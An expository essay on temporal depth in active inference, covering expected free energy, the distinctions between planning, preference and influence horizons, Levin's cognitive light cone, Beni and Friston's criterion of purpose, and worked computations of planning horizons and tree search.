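# Temporal depth in active inference as a measure of how far ahead an agent plans and cares

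## What the proposal claims and the terms it needs

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which perception, learning and action all serve to fit an agent's model of the world to what the agent observes. Researchers have used it to simulate reading, navigation, eye movements and addiction, and some now offer it as a description of agency in general. Temporal depth is how far into the future the agent's model represents the consequences of possible actions.

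If someone says that one agent cares about the next minute and another about the next decade, they could mean that the second agent foresees further ahead, compares longer plans, wants things further in the future, or takes actions with longer-lasting results. Each of these could in principle be measured as a length of time, but the four lengths can differ, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from treating them as one.

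Several active inference researchers have proposed that purposeful agents differ from systems that merely settle into some end state because purposeful agents have models deep enough in time to compare the futures that different actions would bring about. They also propose ranking purposeful agents by how far ahead those futures extend.

In this literature, "depth" can also mean hierarchical depth, which is easy to confuse with temporal depth. A hierarchically deep model has several levels, and the higher ones change more slowly. *‘Seeing the Dark’*, a paper on active inference and conscious experience, distinguishes the two. It associates temporal "thickness" with planning and a tall hierarchy with perception that stays stable over time. The paper also links thickness to degrees of consciousness, but that link is a conjecture, and the proposal about purpose does not depend on it.

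### The parts of the model, with a houseplant

In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) set out the version of the theory in which time passes in steps and everything else comes from a finite list of possibilities. For example, the agent could be a houseplant's owner who wants the plant's leaves upright, with each step lasting one day.

The hidden state is how much water the soil holds around the roots, which she cannot see. The observation, also called an outcome, is whether the leaves stand or droop, which she can see. A table of probabilities connects the two. Wet soil nearly always goes with upright leaves, and dry soil mostly with drooping ones. Another table, one for each action, gives the transitions, which are the chances of the soil changing from one state to another by the next day. Watering makes dry soil wet, and doing nothing lets the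 soil dry out over several days. Together with her belief about the soil at the start, these tables form the core of her generative model, a joint probability model of hidden states, observations and the effects of actions.

She can use the model to predict how the leaves will look after an action she imagines taking. She can also run it backwards to infer from drooping leaves the soil condition that probably explains them, and the theory calls this inference perception.

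The model may be wrong. Friston, Parr and de Vries (2017), in *The graphical brain*, distinguish an agent's generative model from the generative process, which is whatever in the world actually produces the observations. If the plant has root rot, its leaves will droop even when the soil is wet, and an owner whose model doesn't include root rot will keep watering it.

Active inference represents an agent's prior preferences as a probability distribution that is high for the outcomes the agent seeks, whereas most theories of choice assign each outcome a number for how good it is. The agent therefore expects, in a sense, to get what it wants, which Da Costa and his co-authors describe as an optimism bias. If the owner's preferences put 0.9 on upright leaves and 0.1 on drooping ones, the two log probabilities differ by the natural logarithm of nine, about 2.2. This difference serves the same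 purpose as a difference in utility in other theories. If her preferences put 0.5 on each, she would be indifferent.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, match these parts to the philosophical view that action results from belief and desire. Beliefs are the probabilities the agent assigns to hidden states and revises with evidence, and desires are its prior preferences over observations. In this vocabulary, an agent cares about something if it prefers some of the possible outcomes to others, whether or not it feels anything.

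A policy is a sequence of future actions, such as "wait, wait, water", which the agent evaluates as a whole. The agent scores each policy by its expected free energy and assigns more probability to policies with lower scores. It then takes the most probable action for the present step, makes a new observation and starts again.

### What goes into the score

Expected free energy is the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk is the mismatch between what the agent predicts under a policy and what it prefers. Going two weeks without watering is a risky policy because the agent predicts drooping leaves and its preferences assign them a low probability.

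Ambiguity is the uncertainty that would remain about observations even if the hidden state were known. In a dark hallway, the leaves may look upright or limp whatever the soil is like, but by the window their appearance depends closely on the soil. A policy that starts by carrying the plant to the window therefore has lower ambiguity. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compare this preference for less ambiguous observations to that of someone who loses their keys at night and looks first under the streetlight, because they can see whether the keys are there.

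Epistemic value is the information about hidden states that the agent expects from a policy. Suppose the owner thinks wet and dry soil are equally likely, and pushing a finger into the pot would settle the question. The test then has an epistemic value of one bit. If she has just come home from a month away and knows the soil is dry, the same test has no epistemic value, though it is as reliable as before. Low ambiguity therefore doesn't guarantee high epistemic value, because the agent may already know the hidden state.

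Friston and colleagues show that expected free energy can be split either into risk and ambiguity or into epistemic value and pragmatic value, where pragmatic value is how well the expected outcomes satisfy the preferences. Both splits describe the same quantity, so it would be a mistake to add epistemic value to risk and ambiguity as a third term. Because expected free energy already includes epistemic value, an active inference agent will seek information without an added bonus for curiosity.

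### Four lengths of time

Temporal depth is how far ahead the agent's model represents the consequences of possible actions. Planning depth is the number of future steps over which the agent compares policies. Planning depth may well be shorter than temporal depth, because the number of possible policies multiplies with every step. An agent that chooses one of three actions each day has 59,049 possible ten-day policies.

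The preference horizon is the latest future time at which the agent prefers some outcomes to others. The influence horizon is the latest future time at which an action taken now still appreciably changes the probabilities of outcomes.

These differences are hard to see in the standard formalism. In the 2020 synthesis by Da Costa and colleagues, a single number T sets both the number of steps in the model and the number of actions in a policy, and the agent usually compares its predicted states with its preferred ones at that same T. In the 2024 paper by Da Costa and colleagues, the generative models specify one temporal horizon, described as "how much time ahead it plans and represents the world", which covers two quantities. Under the same paper's framework, a modeller can specify preferences separately from predictions, provided the two agree on the parts they share, such as how states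 give rise to observations, so the quantities coincide because modellers usually build them that way.

They can differ when the plant's owner goes on holiday. She goes away tonight and returns on day 10, and nobody will water the plant in between. If she waters it tonight, the leaves stay up through day 6. If she doesn't, they stay up only through day 2. From day 7 they hang either way, so her influence horizon is six days. This example assumes that her model is correct and runs for 14 days, that watering has no drawback for her, and that she compares watering tonight with not watering.

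| Days over which she compares the policies | Days on which she prefers upright leaves | Latest day whose leaves affect tonight's choice | Tonight's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 10 | none | either |
| 4 | 1 to 10 | day 4 | water |
| 14 | 1 to 10 | day 6 | water |
| 14 | 1 to 5 | day 5 | water |
| 14 | day 10 only | none | either |

The third column shows the horizon of concern, which is the latest future time at which the agent's preferences about outcomes can still affect its present choice. "Horizon of concern" is a convenient description, not an established technical term. In the example, it never exceeds the shortest of the planning depth, the preference horizon and the influence horizon, and it can be well below all three. In the last row, the owner looks two weeks ahead, wants something that is ten days away and can affect the next six days, but her preferences give her no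 reason to choose one option over another.

Her choice depends on the influence she believes she has. If she wrongly thinks that one soaking lasts twelve days, she will water tonight because she wants upright leaves on day 10, even though it won't help. To explain why an agent acts, an observer therefore needs the influence horizon in the agent's model, which may differ from the real horizon that limits what the agent can bring about.

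Curiosity can also make an agent appear to plan further ahead than it does. Wilson and colleagues put a simulated agent in a small maze where one arm holds cheese and the other an electric shock, placed at random. A third location holds a cue that shows which arm is which. Once the agent enters either arm, every later action brings the same observation again. The modellers limited the agent to planning one step ahead, so it could not work out that visiting the cue would lead to cheese on the next step. Visiting the cue is still its best first move, because the cue is worth one bit of information in itself. The agent can then go to the cheese, and an observer might easily conclude that it had planned both steps from the start.

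The traps also show that an agent can have preferences without influence. An agent stuck with the shock still prefers cheese, and its model still makes predictions, but its actions can't change what it observes next, so a long preference horizon doesn't help it. Its empowerment, a measure of an agent's influence over its later observations, is zero bits.

### Levin's cognitive light cone

Temporal depth might give a precise form to an informal idea from developmental biology. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, Michael Levin (2019) proposed comparing agents as different as a single cell, an animal and a machine by the boundary, in space and time, of the events each can "measure, model, and try to affect". He called this the agent's cognitive light cone, after the light cone in relativity, which contains the events that a signal from a given point can reach. In Levin's diagram, time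 runs vertically and the three dimensions of space share the horizontal axis. The agent is at the centre, with the past it remembers below and the future it anticipates above.

A tick's region is very small, with hardly any memory or anticipation. A dog's region includes a good deal of the past and a little of the future. Levin thinks you could not get a dog to care about what will happen in two weeks, or several miles away. Humans remember on the order of a hundred years and anticipate decades. These examples are illustrations. Levin calls the scheme semi-quantitative and says it needs much more work before students of animal behaviour or AI could apply it directly.

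Anyone applying Levin's definition would first have to decide which length of time to measure. "Measure, model, and try to affect" combines several conditions, and elsewhere in the paper Levin describes the same boundary as showing what a system can possibly care about. His most extreme example is hard to fit to the definition. Some people are troubled by the eventual fate of the Sun. Their preferences extend billions of years, and their models roughly do too, but it is doubtful that anything they do today has appreciable effects that far ahead. Levin adds that such people are also working toward long-distance space travel, which meets the "try to affect" condition, though trying is a much weaker condition than succeeding.

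Levin also applies the time axis to cancer, where he uses the phrase "temporal horizon of concern" in passing. Healthy cells take part in repairs that maintain a human body for up to about a hundred years, often far longer than the cells themselves live. A cell that has lost electrical contact with its neighbours may turn cancerous and multiply in a way that kills the body, and itself, within a year. On Levin's account, the cell's self has shrunk in time as well as in space. He cites experiments on tadpoles in which changing the voltage of one cell population made genetically normal pigment cells behave like metastatic ones, and others in which the opposite change in voltage kept human cancer genes from producing tumours. These experiments are good evidence that electrical signals between cells matter in cancer, but they did not measure a temporal horizon, and the shortened horizon is Levin's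 interpretation of what the signals do.

The cancer case also shows where temporal depth and the light cone might differ. Levin uses "goal" in the engineer's sense, for the state that a feedback system works to maintain. A simple feedback loop can keep the same goal, its set point, for a century and still have a temporal depth of zero, because it represents nothing beyond the present moment. Levin could reply that tissues are more than simple loops, since his later *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* describes cells that gain a larger capacity for memory and prediction when they join into networks. If so, a tissue does predict some distance ahead, but we can't infer that distance from the fact that a body maintains itself for a hundred years.

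## Temporal depth as a criterion of purpose and care

A thermostat and a person saving for retirement both work towards an end state and correct for disturbances. Levin's light cone places them on one continuous scale. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, object that a single scale obscures a difference between kinds of goal-directedness, and they use temporal depth to distinguish them.

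They start from Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist who catalogued what people mean when they say that a natural process has a goal. Some processes reach their end only through the laws of nature, as when a stone falls to the ground under gravity. Mayr put deliberate behaviour in a separate category, with the example of a pride of lionesses that splits up so that one group can attack while the other cuts off the prey's escape. He held that an individual can act purposefully because it runs a program, genetic or otherwise, whereas a historical process such as evolution can't.

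Beni and Friston keep Mayr's distinction between individuals and historical processes, but they base it on a model of the future instead of a program. This probably changes which individuals count as purposeful. Mayr included a bird starting its migration, but a bird could follow an inherited rule to fly south when the days shorten without representing the coming winter.

### Cooling tea, and tea with milk

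Beni and Friston's simplest case is a cup of tea in a cold room. The tea approaches room temperature whatever temperature it starts at, so one can call room temperature its goal. How fast it cools depends only on the present difference between the tea and the room. Tea at 60 degrees cools at the same rate whether someone boiled it ten minutes ago or has just reheated it. A process like this, whose next state depends only on its present one, is Markovian.

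Beni and Friston relate the cooling to variational free energy, which measures how badly a model accounts for an observation that has already arrived:

F = −log P(o) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)]

Here o is the observation, s is the hidden state, P is the generative model and Q is the system's current belief about the hidden state. The term −log P(o) is the surprisal, which is large for observations that are improbable under the model. The KL term is the divergence between the current belief and the one that Bayes' rule would give. It is never negative, so F is an upper bound on surprisal. Nothing in this formula refers to the future, whereas expected free energy scores future observations under actions the system has yet to take. Beni and Friston claim that some systems minimise only variational free energy, while others also minimise expected free energy. The tea can't minimise expected free energy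 because it has no expectations about what its actions would cause.

Natural selection is harder to dismiss. The equations of selection have the same form as certain equations of Bayesian inference, with each kind of organism corresponding to a hypothesis about what can survive in its environment. Populations can also evolve a greater capacity to evolve, which looks rather like preparing for the future. Beni and Friston present a similar case for evolutionary foresight, then reject it, arguing that evolution lacks temporal depth. That argument would be circular on its own, since whether evolution has temporal depth is the point in dispute. Friston (2018) gives a better reason in *Am I Self-Conscious?*. An agent simulates alternative futures and can reject a bad one without carrying it out, whereas the alternatives in natural selection are real organisms competing in the present, so a bad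 design disappears only after some organism has lived with it.

Someone who adds cold milk to hot tea makes this kind of selection. Beni and Friston score her options by expected cost minus expected information gain. This is the split into pragmatic and epistemic value with the signs reversed. They give no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose she thinks the tea is equally likely to be too hot or fine, and that tea that is too hot will certainly scald her. She gives a comfortable mouthful a preferred probability of 0.9 and a scald 0.1, and milk is sure to make the tea comfortable. The cost of an outcome is minus the natural logarithm of its preferred probability, so a comfortable mouthful costs 0.11 and a scald costs 2.30.

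| Policy | Expected cost | Expected information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink now | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Add milk, then drink | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

By drinking at once, she would learn how hot the tea is, gaining one bit of information (0.69 nats). That doesn't outweigh the likely scald, so she reaches for the milk. Beni and Friston also mention a gentle sip, which would give her the information with less risk of a scald.

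She has to look perhaps a minute ahead to make this choice. The example therefore separates systems that model no consequences from systems that model some, and it would sort agents the same way if they all planned exactly one step ahead.

Beni and Friston hold that a nested system, such as cells that form tissues and tissues that form organs, lacks advanced agency unless at least some of its levels have temporal depth, however many levels it has. They give natural selection and the single cell as examples of hierarchy without temporal depth. They differ most from Levin here, because he finds goals at every level of the body. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin co-wrote, credits even a bacterium with "a bit of predictive power". Experiments could test whether a cell compares the results of different actions, but Beni and Friston don't cite one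 that settles the question.

They also describe their line as one between Markovian and non-Markovian systems, which is less helpful. They say a planner is non-Markovian because what it does now depends on possible future outcomes. To avoid suggesting that the future causes the past, they explain that the planner acts on beliefs it holds now about the future. But if we count those beliefs as part of its present state, its next move depends only on that state, as the tea's does. The usual formal model of an active inference agent is a partially observable Markov decision process, as *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) sets out. The tea drinker differs from the tea in the content of her present state, which includes a comparison of futures.

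### Strange particles

Beni and Friston also try to say in physical terms which systems plan, borrowing the idea of a strange particle. A particle here is anything with a boundary between itself and its surroundings, from a drop of oil to a person. The boundary consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. A particle is strange if its active states don't directly influence its internal states.

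The inside of a strange particle registers an action only through the effects it senses, so it has to infer the action along with the hidden states. A helmsman who can't see the rudder similarly has to work out what it did from the way the ship turns. According to Beni and Friston, such a system "believes" that it will act in the way that minimises expected free energy, and its movements then make this true by removing the mismatch between what it predicted and what it senses. In this literature, believing something only means having internal states that encode a probability distribution. The tea drinker, for example, in effect predicts that her hand will reach for the milk, and this prediction leads her hand to reach for it.

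Such a system can infer its actions without inferring that they are its own. In *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024), the strange particle has beliefs about its actions and the outside world but none about its own internal states, so it can't represent the link between those states and what it does. To represent that link, it needs a higher level with beliefs about the lower one. Friston's 2018 essay treats authorship of one's actions as part of what makes an agent self-conscious, and Beni and Friston reserve the most advanced goal-directedness for systems that model themselves, so a strange particle with only one level meets neither condition.

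Strangeness depends on which states influence which, not on how far ahead a particle predicts, so a particle that predicts one second ahead is as strange as one that predicts years ahead.

The related term "conservative" is harder to interpret. A conservative particle is an active one whose own states have almost no random fluctuations. Early in their paper, Beni and Friston identify purposeful agency with certain conservative systems that appear to plan, but in their conclusion they contrast purposeful systems with historical processes that they describe as "conservative, Markovian". The two statements are compatible if strange particles are a special kind of conservative particle, and in one place they do contrast sophisticated conservative particles with simple ones. In that case, only strangeness distinguishes purposeful systems from other conservative ones. The examples still fit the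 definition badly. The tea merely responds to its surroundings, so it isn't an active particle and can't be a conservative one. Evolution includes genetic drift, which is clearly a random fluctuation.

### Detaching from the present

The argument for tying agency to temporal depth doesn't depend on this physics. In Friston's 2018 version, a system can infer the consequences of an action only if it has a model of the future, because they come after the action. He adds that the model must also extend into the past, because the present has to lie somewhere within the span it covers. He contrasts a vegan, who compares the results of possible actions, with a virus, which is well adapted to its surroundings but makes no such comparison.

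Friston meant this contrast to separate unconscious creatures from conscious ones, which is a much larger claim. A planner needs a model of the future because causes precede effects, but that doesn't show that having such a model makes anything conscious. Someone can accept the argument about agency without accepting the claim about consciousness.

Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, propose a similar criterion for cognition. They were responding to the view that cognition evolved to fit behaviour to a complex and changing environment. On a liberal reading of that view, bacteria are cognitive because they adjust their activity to chemical cues. Corcoran and colleagues think this kind of flexibility isn't enough, and they reserve the word "cognition" for agents that can "detach from the present" and consider situations other than the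 actual one.

Allostasis is an intermediate case. Homeostasis keeps a bodily condition steady by correcting disturbances, while allostasis regulates the body in anticipation of what it will need. A body that starts to warm up before its usual hour of waking is preparing for the future, but it needn't be comparing that morning with any other possible one. Corcoran and colleagues therefore don't count all allostasis as cognition. Beni and Friston, however, describe the step from homeostasis to allostasis as roughly the physiological form of their own criterion, and call the resulting behaviour agentic. The disagreement matters for measuring an agent's horizon because an organism can anticipate a distant future without comparing it with an alternative, and anticipation alone doesn't amount to temporal depth.

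### A measure without a unit

Beni and Friston describe temporal depth as an "operational measure" for telling kinds of goal-directedness apart. They also say that a deeper model can make a system more agentic, which suggests a scale. But they give no unit and no procedure for finding a particular system's depth, and they never compare two agents that plan to different depths. Their argument supports a division into two groups rather than a scale.

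Other papers treat depth as a matter of degree. *'Seeing the Dark'* links depth to degrees of consciousness. Friston's essay suggests that depth varies within one person over a day, and that someone who loses consciousness has a model as thin as a virus's and can respond only by reflex.

Friston also offers something close to a unit of temporal depth, the time a system takes to return to the same state. He has a latte in the park outside his office every morning and goes to midnight mass every Christmas, whereas a virus has no annual habits and is unlikely to last a year. Return times are easy to measure, but they don't show how far ahead a system plans. Halley's comet returns about every 76 years without planning, and some people plan for decades for a retirement that happens only once.

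Even with a good unit, a researcher would need to know where to find the model. Beni and Friston write that sophisticated systems "look as if" they evaluate the consequences of their choices. Friston's essay *The Physics of 'As If'* applies the phrase to people. The evidence for a model equals its accuracy minus its complexity, so people who act to increase the evidence for their models may also reduce complexity. They will then look as if they are making simplifying approximations, but this leaves open whether anything inside them performs the simplification. Corcoran and colleagues note in a footnote that a system's behaviour may fit a description of minimising free energy even if the system performs no such computation.

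A heating timer contains only a clock and a switch. The person who sets it to switch the boiler on at six, so that the house is warm at seven, supplies the foresight. An observer could still describe the timer as a system that foresees a cold morning and compares heating with not heating, a description with a temporal depth of one hour. A more elaborate controller might really simulate the temperature of the house and choose when to start. Since different models can produce the same behaviour, an observer who saw only ordinary mornings might be unable to tell the two devices apart.

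Beni and Friston have a partial answer. They discuss the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by attributing beliefs and desires to it. They say that even for someone who takes this stance, some of the patterns it picks out deserve more weight than others. This seems right. If attributing an hour of foresight to the timer never predicts anything that "it switches on at six" doesn't, there is no reason to attribute it. But someone has to apply this test to each system, and Beni and Friston don't apply it to their own examples, tea and people, relying instead on everyone already agreeing about them.

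### Planning far and caring far

Whether depth is evidence of care depends on what care is. Doctor and colleagues define care as concern for relieving stress, which is the gap between current and optimal conditions. They define intelligence as the degree to which an agent can identify and seek that relief. They would judge what an agent cares about by what it spends energy trying to achieve when circumstances get in the way.

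This definition doesn't require a model of the future. A bacterium that works to keep up its supply of sugar cares about sugar in this sense, and a thermostat would seem to care a little about the temperature of the room. Doctor and colleagues can accept this, because they think it futile to ask whether a thing is cognitive and prefer to ask how much and in what way. Beni and Friston say that you and I can have goals and the weather can't. A simple feedback loop therefore has a small amount of care on Doctor and colleagues' account, but it has none of the goals that depend on foresight in Beni and Friston's.

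Even where the two groups agree on the ordering, nobody has measured values for it. Doctor and colleagues think a dog probably can't care about something two months and 100 miles away. That limit is looser than the one Levin gave in 2019, and both are only illustrations.

Doctor and colleagues also separate an agent's "Care light cone" from its physical one, which contains the states it could reach. They allow that an agent may care about things too distant to interact with it, and may be able to reach states it doesn't care about. But elsewhere in the paper they describe concern as practical, meaning that the agent is willing and able to spend energy on monitoring and controlling what it is concerned about. This is hard to reconcile with caring about things out of reach. Their main example of expanded care is the Bodhisattva vow, in which a Buddhist undertakes to achieve awakening for the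 sake of all sentient life throughout time and space. A sincere person gains an unlimited horizon on the day she takes the vow if care can extend to what is out of reach, but her horizon barely changes that day if care requires the ability to control.

The vow also shows that care varies in how many others it includes, as well as in how far ahead it extends. Doctor and colleagues think that an agent's boundary grows when the agent takes on others' stress as its own concern. A nurse absorbed in a patient's next hour would score lower on temporal depth than an investor planning his own next thirty years, but few people would call the investor more caring.

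Temporal depth can also mislead about a single agent's own concerns, because the agent's model may predict distant events that the agent doesn't care about. The tea drinker may foresee that the dregs in her cup will dry by Thursday and not mind. If she is indifferent among Thursday's n possible observations, each has a preferred probability of 1/n. Thursday's expected cost is then log n under every policy, so it cancels out when she compares them.

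The information she expects to gain on Thursday doesn't cancel out. An agent with no preferences about outcomes could therefore still make elaborate plans for Thursday, purely to find things out. An observer who measured its large planning depth would be wrong to infer that it preferred any outcome over another.

An active inference agent's generative model includes its preferences, so a defender of the proposal could correctly reply that a deep model is more than a long forecast. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* points out that these preferences make the agent's behaviour goal-directed. But they may not extend as far ahead as the predictions do, since a modeller can specify the two separately.

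### Are preferences desires?

Some philosophers have a more basic worry that a theory built out of predictions has no room for caring. Their target is usually predictive processing, the family of theories that includes active inference and holds that the brain works by reducing errors in its predictions. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) reviews the dispute. The Humean view, named after David Hume, explains action through beliefs and desires, and holds that only desires move anyone to act. You ought to change a belief that doesn't match the world, whereas an unmet desire gives you a reason to change the world.

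Critics ask why an agent that wanted only to predict well wouldn't shut itself in a dark room, where it could predict darkness and always be right. One common answer is that the agent has optimistic predictions that it doesn't easily revise, such as that it will be fed and will encounter new things, and these would fail in a dark room.

The philosopher Colin Klein objects to this answer, and Junker and colleagues explain his objection with an example. Suppose a thirsty woman drinks because of her prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". The prediction has to withstand contrary evidence, or else she would learn from a long thirst that she doesn't drink when thirsty. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, she ought to drop the prediction at once. To get both cases right, the prediction would need exceptions for nearly every situation she could meet. A Humean can instead say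 that her beliefs follow the evidence as usual and that she no longer wants the water.

Andy Clark's *Beyond desire?* (2020) defends the view that predictions are enough to explain desire. Clark thinks desires are real but consist of webs of prior "beliefs". As Junker and colleagues describe his account, a person who wants something predicts what she would observe if she had it. Because this prediction doesn't match what she observes now, she acts to remove the error. Clark describes desires as "varying forms and time-scales of prediction" and holds that the more precise ones have more power to move us. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, develop a related answer from the idea that the brain prioritizes certain predictions.

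Junker and colleagues argue that both sides conflate two theories. In one, optimistic predictions drive action directly, and there are no separate desires. In the other, introduced with expected free energy, the agent scores policies against the outcomes it prefers. Such an agent can believe that its tea is too hot while preferring that it be comfortable. Junker and colleagues conclude that its preferences function as desires, even though they are expressed mathematically as probabilities. The theory can then explain more of what agents do, but its proponents can no longer claim that it uses only one kind of mental state.

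For agents that compare policies, Junker and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. Calculating risk requires separate distributions for predictions and preferences. If an agent's preferences were simply its predictions, it would never have any risk to reduce. Clark could answer that both are predictions, one about what will happen and one about what the agent would observe if things went as it wished, but then he too would have to distinguish the predictions that move the agent to act from those that don't.

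The dispute therefore makes less difference to measurement than one might expect. Suppose one woman is saving for a pension she will draw in thirty years, and another knows the date of an eclipse thirty years away but has no interest in it. Clark would say that the saver's prediction shapes what she does now and the other woman's does not. Junker and colleagues would say that the saver has a desire as well as a belief. On either account, someone who knew only that both women's models extend thirty years ahead couldn't tell which of them cared.

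## Computing how far a single-timescale model plans

If we could read every table in an agent's model, finding out how far ahead the agent plans should be easy, because the model specifies the horizon, as Da Costa and colleagues note in their 2024 paper. Finding out how much of that horizon matters takes some computing. An agent may look forty steps ahead when only the first four affect its choice, or it may drop most futures long before step forty because there are too many to check.

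The simplest model has a single timescale and represents the future as one sequence of steps, such as days for the plant's owner or moves for a chess player.

### From scores to choices

An agent that plans T steps ahead scores a policy by adding up its expected free energy step by step:

G(π) = Σₜ { KL[Q(oₜ | π) ‖ C(oₜ)] + E[H(oₜ | sₜ)] }, for t = 1, 2, …, T

Here π is the policy, G(π) is its score, T is the planning depth, and t counts the steps from now. The outcome at step t is oₜ, and the hidden state behind it is sₜ. Q(oₜ | π) is the distribution of outcomes the agent predicts for step t if it follows the policy, and C(oₜ) is its prior preferences over those outcomes. The KL divergence between the two is the risk. H(oₜ | sₜ) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the outcome given the hidden state. The ambiguity is the average of this entropy, written E, over the hidden states the agent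 expects under the policy. Σₜ sums over all T steps.

A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(π) = exp[−γG(π)] / Σ exp[−γG(π′)]

The sum in the denominator runs over every policy π′ the agent considers, so the probabilities add up to one. When the precision γ is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when it is very high, the agent nearly always picks the policy with the lowest score. The probability of an action now is the sum of the probabilities of all the policies that begin with it.

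With a known model, the calculation is mechanical. It starts from the agent's current belief about the hidden state, uses the transition tables to predict the state one step at a time under a policy, and converts each predicted state into predicted outcomes. It then adds up the risk and ambiguity, repeats these steps for every other policy, and applies the softmax. Da Costa and colleagues let the agent either take the most probable action or sample an action according to the probabilities. They recommend sampling when the model is meant to describe behavioural data.

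Published versions of the formula differ in some details. Many place the preferences on hidden states instead of outcomes. Da Costa and colleagues compute the risk over whole future paths instead of adding it up step by step. This lets a modeller express preferences about order, such as wanting the pay cheque to arrive before the rent is due. The two ways of computing risk agree when everything is certain and the preferences treat each step separately, as in the example that follows.

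### A fork in the road

An agent must choose between two paths. Path A brings an outcome worth 1 at step 1 and nothing afterwards. Path B brings nothing until step 4, when it brings an outcome worth 3. These values are log-preferences relative to getting nothing, which is worth 0. The agent knows all this for certain, and its precision is 1.

Because everything is certain, there is no ambiguity, and the risk at each step is the negative logarithm of the preferred probability of whatever happens. Values of 0, 1 and 3 correspond to preferred probabilities of about 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844. A step that yields nothing therefore adds 3.17 to the score, the small outcome adds 2.17 and the large one adds 0.17.

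| T | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.17 | 3.17 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 5.34 | 6.34 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 8.51 | 9.51 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 4 | 11.68 | 9.68 | 0.119 | 0.881 |

Both scores rise with T because every step adds some risk, but the softmax depends only on the difference between them. When T is less than 4, the difference is 1 in favour of A, so the agent takes A with probability 0.731. At T = 4, the difference is 2 in favour of B, so the agent takes B with probability 0.881.

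Looking more than four steps ahead doesn't change the choice probabilities, since the two paths are the same from then on. An agent with T = 40 therefore has a planning depth of 40 but a horizon of concern of 4. Anyone with access to the model can find the horizon of concern by recomputing the choice for T = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and noting the last T at which the probabilities change. The result depends on the fork, so the same agent would have a horizon of concern of 30 at a fork where the larger outcome came at step 30.

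### What the modeller decides

How far an agent looks ahead depends partly on T and partly on whether it scores every step. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) begins with a formula for ordinary active inference that scores only the final step of a policy. In the fork, an agent using that rule would be indifferent at T = 2 and T = 3, because both paths then end in nothing. At T = 4 it would take B with probability 0.953. At T = 5 it would be indifferent again, because the step where the paths differ would no longer be the last.

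The modeller also chooses between a fixed end point and a moving window. An agent with a fixed end point plans fewer steps ahead as the end approaches, like a student with a Friday exam who plans four days ahead on Monday and one day ahead on Thursday. An agent with a moving window always plans the same number of steps ahead, like a weather forecaster who looks ten days ahead every day. If the agent with a fixed end point reaches the fork with only three steps left, it takes A, even though it would have preferred B a step earlier with the same model and preferences. An agent with a moving window of four steps would prefer B whenever it arrived.

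Preferences can stay the same throughout or vary with time. Da Costa and colleagues simulate a T-maze similar to the one with the cheese and the electric shock, except that the agent can leave an arm after entering it. One arm pays $1,000 for each step spent there, the other costs $1,000 for each step, and the agent has two steps. If it looks at the cue first, it can then collect $1,000 for certain. If it gambles on an arm, it collects $2,000 if it guesses right, or switches arms and ends up with nothing if it guesses wrong. Both options average $1,000, but the gamble is riskier, so the active inference agent looks at the cue. Suppose instead that the horizon was still two steps but only the second step counted. The gambler would end up in the paying arm either way, so looking at the cue would no longer be safer.

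Finally, the formula counts an outcome at step T in full but ignores one at step T + 1. A modeller can instead discount, multiplying the value of an outcome by some factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, path B's outcome is worth 3 × 0.9³, or about 2.19, and the agent takes B with probability 0.766. With a factor of 0.5, it is worth only 0.375, and the agent takes A with probability 0.651. At a factor of about 0.69, the agent is equally likely to take either path. The agent with a factor of 0.5 compares both paths up to step 4, yet it usually takes A, as does an agent that can't see past step 3. Discounting also leaves no particular step as the last one that matters, so a modeller who wants to state a horizon has to choose a weight below which outcomes no longer count.

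### Too many futures

The fork has only two policies. If the agent could choose between two actions at every step, it would have 1,024 policies at T = 10 and 1,048,576 at T = 20. At a thousandth of a second per policy, checking them all would take about a second at T = 10, 17 minutes at T = 20, and 35 years at T = 40.

*Branching Time Active Inference* (Champion, Bowman and Grześ, 2021) measured this growth on a task that works like a longer fork. Five of the agent's seven actions lead straight to bad states. The other two begin paths that look equally good for several steps, but the shorter path is a trap and only the longer one stays good. The agent can't tell them apart unless it plans one step past the end of the shorter path. The task has three versions, which require planning 3, 5 and 8 steps ahead.

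| Steps the agent must plan | Possible policies | Standard active inference | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 343 | 14.8 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 1,177 seconds | 0.19 seconds |
| 8 | 5,764,801 | ran out of memory | 0.84 seconds |

The standard agent stores a separate belief about the hidden state for every policy at every step, and at eight steps this was too much for a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. The tree search, called branching-time active inference, lets policies that start in the same way share their early steps, and it builds only the branches that seem worth examining. It starts with the present state alone. In each round of planning it moves down from the present, choosing at every junction the branch with the highest value of

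−g + c√(ln n / m)

where g is the average cost found along that branch so far, m is the number of times the search has taken the branch, n is the number of times it has reached the junction, and c sets how much it favours neglected branches. At the end of the branch it adds one new state for each possible action and scores them by risk and ambiguity. It then passes the best score back up the tree and starts another round.

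The search needed ten rounds for the two easier versions and twenty for the hardest. With ten or fifteen rounds on the hardest version, it took the good path in only about half of 100 runs, as if it were choosing at random between the two paths that looked good. The times in the table somewhat overstate the tree search's advantage, because it ran in C++, which is usually faster than the Matlab used for the standard agent. The task also suits tree search very well, since five of the seven actions are obviously bad and the search can abandon them at once. Neither point changes the fact that five million policies do not fit into memory.

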